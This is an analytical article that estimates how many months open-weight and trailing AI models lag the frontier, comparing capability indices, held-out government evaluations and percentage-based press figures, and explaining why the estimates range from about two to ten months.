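# How many months trailing and open-weight AI models lag the frontier, and what the gap says about near-peers

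## What it means for a model to be months behind

A small group of companies, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other developers reach the same level later, and some of them, many in China, publish their models for anyone to download. Several research groups have estimated this delay for 2025 and 2026, and their figures range from about two months to about ten.

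Some people argue that no AI project could seize control alone, because rivals close behind it would have nearly the same capabilities and could resist. The argument depends on how close the rivals are and on what "two months behind" or "ten months behind" means, which varies among the people who publish such figures.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can mostly test only what companies release, so the estimates follow the *public frontier*, which excludes stronger models that companies keep for their own use. The developer of a *closed* model keeps its weights (the billions of learned numbers that make the model work) private and offers the model only through its own service or its partners. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. Open models usually trail the frontier, but some closed models do too. Alibaba's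 Qwen3-Max trails the American leaders, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists it as closed. Frontier developers can also release open models, as OpenAI did when it published the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Putting models on one scale

To say when one model caught up with another, one needs a score for each. Scores come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. A single benchmark does not last long enough, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The best models come to solve nearly every task, and the test can no longer separate them. A benchmark also cannot separate models that are too weak for it. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very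 hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT.

A *capability index* gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The one that matters most here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The idea behind it comes from Item Response Theory (IRT), a body of statistical methods from educational testing. Suppose that a group of students sits an exam, but not every student answers every question. A student who gets hard questions right should receive more credit, and a question is hard if strong students get it wrong. This sounds circular. But if enough students share enough questions, a computer can solve for the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties at the same time. For AI, models take the place of the students. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a task is

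P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, uses this version on individual tasks. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, used an ability scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four.

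ECI uses scores on whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each benchmark, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calculates a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)). The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible model–benchmark pairs, but enough models share benchmarks to place them all on one scale. The fit uses no dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises in a nearly straight line over time, which is some reason to trust the scale.

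A single score cannot fully describe a model's capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A follower could therefore match an older leader on the index and still be well behind it at a particular skill. The scores are also hard to interpret. *Time horizons*, a rival measure, express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that ECI gives up any such external unit in order to combine many benchmarks, which makes it harder to interpret. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score of 150 means nothing by itself. Differences between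 scores are more informative, since a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index.

### Counting the months

With scores and dates in hand, the lag is a subtraction:

lag = D − T,

where D is the release date of the trailing model and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached at least the same score. For a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the same formula.

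For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 in the table that Epoch AI published in late May 2026. Finding T means checking the closed models in order of release. GPT-5 (7 August 2025) scores 150.00, GPT-5 Pro (October) 150.21 and GPT-5.1 (mid-November) 149.71, all below K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.45 and is the first to pass it. K2.6 came out 153 days, or five months, later.

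No closed model scored at or near 151.60, because the frontier moves in jumps. As a result, a tiny difference in score can change the lag a lot. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.22 on its release on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 was the first closed model to match it, which gives a lag of 5.7 months. OpenAI's o3-pro had scored 148.13 on 10 June 2025, and if it had scored a tenth of a point more, the lag would have been 7.6 months.

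The scores are estimates, and Epoch publishes an interval for each. Kimi K2.6's runs from 148.44 to 159.28. Here is the same calculation at both ends:

| Kimi K2.6's score | First closed model at or above it | Release of that model | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.44 (low end) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.60 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
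| 159.28 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 23 April 2026 | none: Kimi was three days early |

The range of zero to eight months is too wide, because the calculation moves Kimi's score and holds every other model's fixed. Epoch AI gets its intervals by drawing a random sample from its whole collection of benchmark scores, refitting the index, and repeating this many times. A sample that makes Kimi look strong will tend to make other recent models look strong too. The similar shapes of the intervals are some evidence of this. Kimi K2.6's runs from about 3 points below its best estimate to 8 above, Gemini 3 Pro's does the same, and GPT-5's is very similar. We would expect that pattern if much of the uncertainty is about where the whole top of the scale sits. If Kimi K2.6 really belongs at 159, Gemini 3 Pro probably belongs at about 161, and the lag is still around five months.

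Epoch compares the two models within each random sample so that errors common to both cancel. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient rule, an open model can "catch up" with a closed one that Epoch's best estimate still places above it, so Epoch's published average lag of four months for early 2026 is shorter than a stricter rule would give.

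The size of the gap also depends on which date is used for the leading model. Epoch's table has two dates for OpenAI's o3, a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model dated 1 December 2025, trails by 7.5 months because the earliest models to match it are those OpenAI released that April. Counted from o3's publication date, it trails by more than 11 months. The April date is more useful to people who care about when the public could use a capability, while those who care about when a leading developer had it will want the December date or an even earlier one.

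### After release day

The formula gives the lag on the day the trailing model comes out, which is the shortest lag that model will ever have. The date T is fixed, so the best open model falls one day further behind each day until a better one comes out.

The Kimi models show how the lag grows by a day each day until a strong enough release reduces it. On 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind. By 19 April it was 255 days behind, or 8.4 months. Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, but GPT-5 was also the first model to match its score of 149.94, so it did not reduce the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and the lag fell to 153 days. By 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ends, it had grown to 191 days, or 6.3 months.

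Two people can therefore report different lags from the same scores and the same rule, depending on whether they measure on an open model's release day or average over every day. Over the 83 days before Kimi K2.6 arrived, the best open model was on average 7.0 months behind, while Kimi K2.5's release-day figure was 5.7. Epoch's average of four months is also a daily average, but it is lower than these because of the lenient 5% rule. The daily average is the better guide to whether a rival would be near at some particular moment, since that moment may not fall on an open model's release day.

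### Score gaps and percentage gaps

A model's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The *score gap* is the difference between their scores on the same day. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the highest closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, about 6 points above it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, which widened the score gap to nearly 8 points, while the lag grew by three days. yaroslavvb makes the same distinction using GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months before, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

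Dividing a score gap by the frontier's rate of progress converts it to months. Ho and colleagues did this for the leading companies. The companies' ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on an unscaled index, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so they concluded that the companies were "within a year of each other" and more likely a few months apart. (The division gives a little over four months.) The method works quite well for Kimi K2.6. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier rose 7.7 points in 210 days, or about 1.1 points a month, so a 6.1-point gap is about five and a half months, compared with five by the formula. This agreement depends on steady progress. If the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays five months behind will fall further and further behind in points, and presumably in capability.

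Press reports often give a third kind of figure, a percentage, which is the least useful of the three. Many of these percentages come from the Arena leaderboard, which rates models from human votes between pairs of them, much as chess ratings come from games. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and concludes that the gap between the countries "has effectively closed".

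The 2.7% comes from Arena scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model (The Next Web, 2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464, but the rating scale has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have produced a lead of 8.4%. If Arena ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means the leader would win only slightly more than half the votes, about 56 in every 100. The ratings contain no dates, so this lead cannot be converted into months. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023 and describes a collapse. The gap may well have shrunk since 2023, but this comparison cannot show it, because the older gaps are differences in test scores and the 2.7% is a share of rating points.

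### Public tests and held-out tests

All of these measures share the faults of the tests they are based on. The tasks in a public benchmark, and often the answers, are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model for the kinds of tasks in a well-known benchmark. Either way, the score rises more than the ability does. If every developer did this equally, the measured lag would barely change. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively, in which case ECI understates the gap.

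A *held-out* benchmark uses tasks that are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one, PortBench, where models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek had reported its model as about level with Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks it chose. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not flatter a model by leaving out tests that went badly.

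Training on the test is not the only possible explanation for the difference. GPQA-Diamond is nearly saturated, so at 90% a stronger model has little room to score higher. PortBench tests a long programming job rather than short questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may be weaker at long jobs. It also scored 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% on CAISI's cyber benchmark, whose tasks came from an existing training platform at Arizona State University. Tuning, saturation and a real weakness at long tasks would all produce the same pattern, and two scores per model are not enough to distinguish them. In each case, a set of tests made up mostly of short, public, nearly solved benchmarks will make the follower look closer than it is.

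## Public capability indices: estimates of two to four months

The shortest published lags come from capability indices, which draw mostly on public tests. Epoch AI has estimated the gap between open and closed models several times, most recently from ECI. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own index, and others have calculated lags from its scores.

### From sixteen months to three

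Epoch AI's report of November 2024 put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones on benchmarks. In one of its examples, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, matched OpenAI's GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023.

Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after GPT-4, which is roughly how long the public waited for a downloadable model at least as good as GPT-4. That figure greatly overstates how far the best open model was behind in July 2024, because Llama was much better than GPT-4. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI measured 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and 49% for GPT-4o, which was then ten weeks old. The first closed model to beat Llama's score was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 56% and had come out just a month before Llama.

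In October 2025 Epoch AI made a new estimate from ECI, covering models since January 2023. Across the scores that both closed and open models had reached, it measured how much later open models got there. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's headline figure is three months. On average, the best open model scored 7 ECI points below the best closed model at the same date, with an interval from 0 to 14.

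The lag varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V2, an open model released in May 2024, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. In July, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and by Epoch's count open models stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

Both were near-ties. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, and Llama scored 128 to Claude's 130. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up when the difference is not statistically significant. Without this rule, the two October averages, a 7-point gap and a lag of three and a half months, do not fit together. The frontier rose from GPT-4's 126 to GPT-5's 150 in 29 months, or about 10 points a year, so 7 points is more than eight months of progress. The next estimate had the same mismatch, and this time Epoch published enough detail to explain it.

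### Four months or six

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate covers 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch estimates that the index has recently risen 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the frontier takes 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain 8 points, and more than five and a half months to gain even 7, the bottom of the interval. Epoch's own illustration has the same problem, because Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

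Both figures can be right because Epoch allowed for near-ties only when it measured the lag in months. For the score gap, it subtracted the open model's best estimate from the closed model's. For the lag, it counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the random samples. Epoch adds that the lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. Eight points in six months is 16 points a year, which is close enough to the trend, given rounding. The scores in Epoch's table give similar averages over the 148 days, with the best closed model 8.1 points ahead of the best open one and a strict lag of about seven months.

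Kimi K2.6 shows how the allowance works. Under the strict rule, it was 153 days behind on its release, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score of 151.60 in November. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December, scores 154.19. If Kimi beats GPT-5.2 Pro in 6% of the samples, that model counts as matched, and it remained the best closed model until 4 February 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The lag therefore falls to 75 days, although Kimi's score is unchanged and still 2.6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro's on the best estimate.

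The allowance also shortens the measured lag of an open model that evaluators have run on few benchmarks, because its score varies more from sample to sample and so ties with more closed models. The effect could be large, since the intervals in Epoch's table span about 10 points for most recent models but nearly 20 for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max.

Four months is therefore best read as the shortest average lag that the data do not rule out. Six months is the better central estimate from the same scores. Requiring the open model to win in 95% of the samples would give the longest such lag, but Epoch does not report that figure. Tests whose tasks are not public give even longer lags.

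It is also doubtful that the lag grew between the two estimates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as "widening slightly" since October. But the May estimate of four months is well inside October's interval, and Epoch changed its method. The October figure weights every ECI score equally over almost three years, while the May figure weights every day equally over five months. Epoch also refits the index as new results come in, which changes the scale. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which Epoch used in October to illustrate the 7-point gap, were 5.8 points apart in the table at the time and are 2.7 points apart in the May table.

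Epoch AI also used ECI to compare countries and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is longer than the open–closed figure, even though the best open models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly Chinese. Part of the difference is that Llama 3.1, which closed the open gap for a while in 2024, is American. The allowance for near-ties may explain some of the rest, since a strict count gives about seven months for early 2026.

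### Lags from the Artificial Analysis scores

The lowest estimates of the lag come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's results on a set of tests. In a snapshot of 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb tracked 324 open models on the index and kept the 23 that beat every earlier open model. The largest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. The smallest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Recent releases lag by two to three and a half months.

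The starting point of this apparently dramatic catch-up is uncertain. In Epoch's October 2025 table, DeepSeek V3 scores 132.34, and the first closed models to score higher are o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, which gives a lag of 3.4 months for the same model on the same day.

The two indices disagree so much partly because yaroslavvb scores every model on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis tests, which are hard enough to separate the models of 2026. Old models solve very little of them, so their order depends largely on noise. yaroslavvb warns of this for models from 2023, and the list leaves out Solar Mini, which would have set a record in early 2024, because the index ranked it above open models that were stronger at the time. The same problem may well extend into late 2024. Because the formula matches each open model to the earliest closed model with at least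 the same score, one old closed model with a lucky score can add months to the lag. Noise therefore lengthens the lag here, whereas it shortens the lag under Epoch's method, which allows for near-ties.

At the recent end the bias runs the other way, because yaroslavvb measures each lag on the open model's release day. Since the lag then grows by a day each day, the daily average is higher:

average lag = release-day lag + half the wait until the next record-setting open release.

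There were 23 such releases between 2023 and June 2026, or about one every two months, so the daily average lag is roughly a month longer than the release-day figures. The difference is larger if the releases are bunched, since long waits contribute more days. The release-day range of 2 to 3.5 months becomes about 3 to 4.5 months, which is near Epoch's lenient figure of four.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure. It avoids the problem of old models on new tests by using a different scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines as an IRT estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The index is similar to ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September. On 3 December it was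 still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind.

His other release-day lags are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B (counted from the release of GPT-4o), 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which was the best American open model in December 2026. Different estimates have therefore put Llama 3.1 405B 16 months behind the frontier, ten weeks behind it and level with it on the day of its release.

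These estimates show no steady trend, up or down. An index lag doesn't measure how useful a model is in practice. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were both three to four months behind at release, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

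According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted curves to the time horizons that METR, a research nonprofit, measures for AI models. Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that this agrees with Epoch's four months, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons in ECI, so the two estimates share data. Epoch's four months also depends on its allowance for near-ties, and its strict figure is six months.

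Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling their time horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would catch up within about a year. Two fitted curves seem to me too little evidence for that forecast. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

The lag is also measured for the best open model, which needs hardware that few people own. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone who runs a downloaded model on one machine is much more than four months behind.

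### Small percentages and long lags

Percentages make the gap look even smaller. A figure like Stanford HAI's 2.7% means something different on each scale. On ECI, the best closed model scored 159.35 in late May 2026, so a 2.7% gap would be 4.3 points, or about three and a half months at a growth rate of 14 to 15 points a year. A 6% gap would be nearly 10 points, or about eight months. The advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months but equals only 16% of GPT-5's score.

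The gap at the end of 2024 could be accurately reported as small or large, depending on the test. OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, which Epoch AI names as the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. In the October 2025 ECI table, o1 led DeepSeek V3 by 8.2 points, or 6%.

Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score rises on the same scale. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's Arena lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. yaroslavvb estimates that the lag fell from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months over roughly the same period.

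### The revised index of late 2026

In the second half of 2026 the score gap on the Intelligence Index appeared to blow open. These are the scores that Tom's Hardware reported:

| Date | Index version | Best closed model | Best Kimi model | Gap in points | Gap as share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 4.1 series | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 | 5% |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 | 17% |
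| Late November 2026 | 5.0 series | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 | 28% |

The November row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which presents the gap as a sign that Chinese developers are falling further behind the frontier. But each row uses a different set of tests. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower in September than Claude Fable 5 did in July, which is hard to explain except by the change of tests. Raschka (2026), who lists the old and new scores separately in a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models.

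Version 4.1.1 consisted of nine tests, Artificial Analysis reports, among them GPQA-Diamond, on which the best open and closed models had come within a point of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows what replaced them in version 5.0.1. GPQA-Diamond is gone. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, has given way to a selection of 1,000 questions from it, and CritPt, a science test, to its hard subset. Workplace projects that span several simulated weeks now make up 15% of the score. (Tom's Hardware attributes some of the Chinese models' decline to AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, as an added benchmark, but it was already part of version 4.1.1.)

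Changing the tests in an index can widen the score gap between two models while the lag stays the same. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted tests. Both models score 90% on five of them, and on the other five the leader scores 40% and the follower 20%. The averages are 65% and 55%, a gap of 10 points. If the five tests on which they tied are replaced with hard ones on which they again score 40% and 20%, the averages become 40% and 20%. The gap doubles to 20 points, although the models and their release dates have not changed.

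The Progress Index allows a fairer comparison over time. Raschka's figures for 3 December are 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 31 points. Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 by 9 June, so the frontier had risen by at most 45 points in a little under six months. At that rate, 31 points is about four months of progress, while the lag formula gives 93 days. Most of the apparent widening therefore seems to come from the new tests and a strong Anthropic release, and the lag itself had grown little, if at all, since the summer.

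Tom's Hardware also writes that the gap could grow to nine months. This is a forecast, not a measurement of the present lag. It rests on tighter American export controls and measures against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), both of which could slow Chinese developers. The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between the open model GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier. This appears to be Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cyber capabilities.

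At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's page still put the gap in general capabilities at four months and 8 points. The newest open model behind those figures is Kimi K2.6, from April, so they do not cover Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, or the Claude Fable models that those two followed.

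## Held-out tests: estimates of six to ten months

Most of the tests behind those indices are public. When evaluators keep the tasks private, followers look further behind, and the lag is usually six to ten months. The most detailed such estimate comes from CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

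CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Seven are public. The other two are PortBench, which is CAISI's own program-translation test, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, at maximum reasoning effort, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For tests that require models to complete a task with tools, CAISI gave every model the same agent program and the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It then fitted the simplest version of IRT to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It weighted all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within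 each domain, so ARC-AGI-2, the only benchmark in its domain, had as much weight as the three mathematics tests together.

DeepSeek's V4 scored 800, about the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

CAISI gives V4's score a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4, scored 1260. If GPT-5 scored near 800, the frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the interval reflects only the noise in these particular tests, and a different choice of tests could change the estimated lag by months.

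The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 is large. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so 460 points multiply them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 60% chance.

No single benchmark in the results shows a gap that wide. On PortBench, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, an odds ratio of only about 4.5. A narrower gap is to be expected when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves a third of the tasks on some test 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds by 14 on every task gives GPT-5.5 success rates of 99.9%, 93% and 12%, an average of 69%. The averages understate the difference in ability because both models solve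 nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones.

### Where the gap is

These are CAISI's scores for V4 and three American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
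| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall ability | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

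V4 is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the six public tests outside cybersecurity, and it beats Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But it is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the cybersecurity test, is weaker evidence than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only part of the test and estimated the rest.

A large gap in points can correspond to a short lag in time. On ARC-AGI-2, closed models first reached about V4's level in November 2025, five months before V4 came out, and then improved very quickly. This match is approximate because CAISI scores the test a little differently from ARC Prize. GPT-5, the model that V4 resembles overall, had scored far lower on these puzzles. If the two are level, V4 must trail GPT-5 at something else. CAISI's eight-month estimate is an average across skills, and V4's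 lag probably differs by several months from one skill to another.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that the model is "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on standard reasoning benchmarks. By DeepSeek's measurements, V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on these benchmarks and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were then four to five months old, which fits the estimate. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of work with tools, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, so the lag there is also about five months.

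CAISI contrasts its own estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's published scores, which it reads as placing V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were about two months old. Many of those scores do make V4 look that good, but DeepSeek's written claim was more modest. The actual disagreement is between a lag of roughly five months and one of eight and a half.

The same pattern of scores appeared in September, when *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a smaller DeepSeek model scored 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given what happened with V4, a tie on a benchmark the developer chose is poor evidence of parity.

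### CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested an earlier open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, on its release in November 2025, but did not give its lag in months (CAISI, 2025). It called the model the most capable from any Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and placed it below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software engineering and cyber tasks. Opus 4 was then more than five months old.

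K2 Thinking's individual scores are uneven in the same way as V4's. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%. On the Stanford mathematics problems, it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which requires repairing real code, K2 Thinking scored 56.2%, GPT-5 63.0% and Opus 4 66.7%. So its lag was under three months on mathematics and over five on software. All of these tests were public, so a gap on long jobs can show up even where a developer could have trained on the answers.

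In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the strongest open-weight model at that point, and its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. (CAISI put it closer on cyber, level with a model from February.)

In the less than eight weeks between V4 and GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model seems to have covered four months of frontier progress, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The test scores do not show a jump that large. On seven of the eight tests that CAISI lists for both models, the two scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 is clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive, where CAISI had estimated V4's score from a sample. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 scored 43.8%, with standard errors of about five points.

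CAISI changed the suite between the two estimates. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, which left PortBench as the only held-out test of capability, and added ExploitBench, a public test of writing software exploits. The effect on the estimated lag is hard to work out, because dropping ARC-AGI-2 removes a Chinese model's 33-point deficit against GPT-5.5 but also removes a test on which V4 had easily outscored GPT-5. The difference between the eight-month and six-month estimates therefore doesn't show that Chinese models caught up by two months.

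Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested it on PortBench, it scored 42%, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6. However, a single private test can also misjudge a model, including a closed one. Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, about the same as Opus 4.6, even though it scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified.

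### WeirdML and a comparison of 17 benchmarks

Independent evaluators have found similar or longer lags. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that require a model to examine data carefully and write code that learns from it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses it to compare models from GPT-4 onwards. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the closed reasoning models, jumped ahead in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later but did not catch up, and neither did an improved R1 in May 2025. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched o1 on these tasks.

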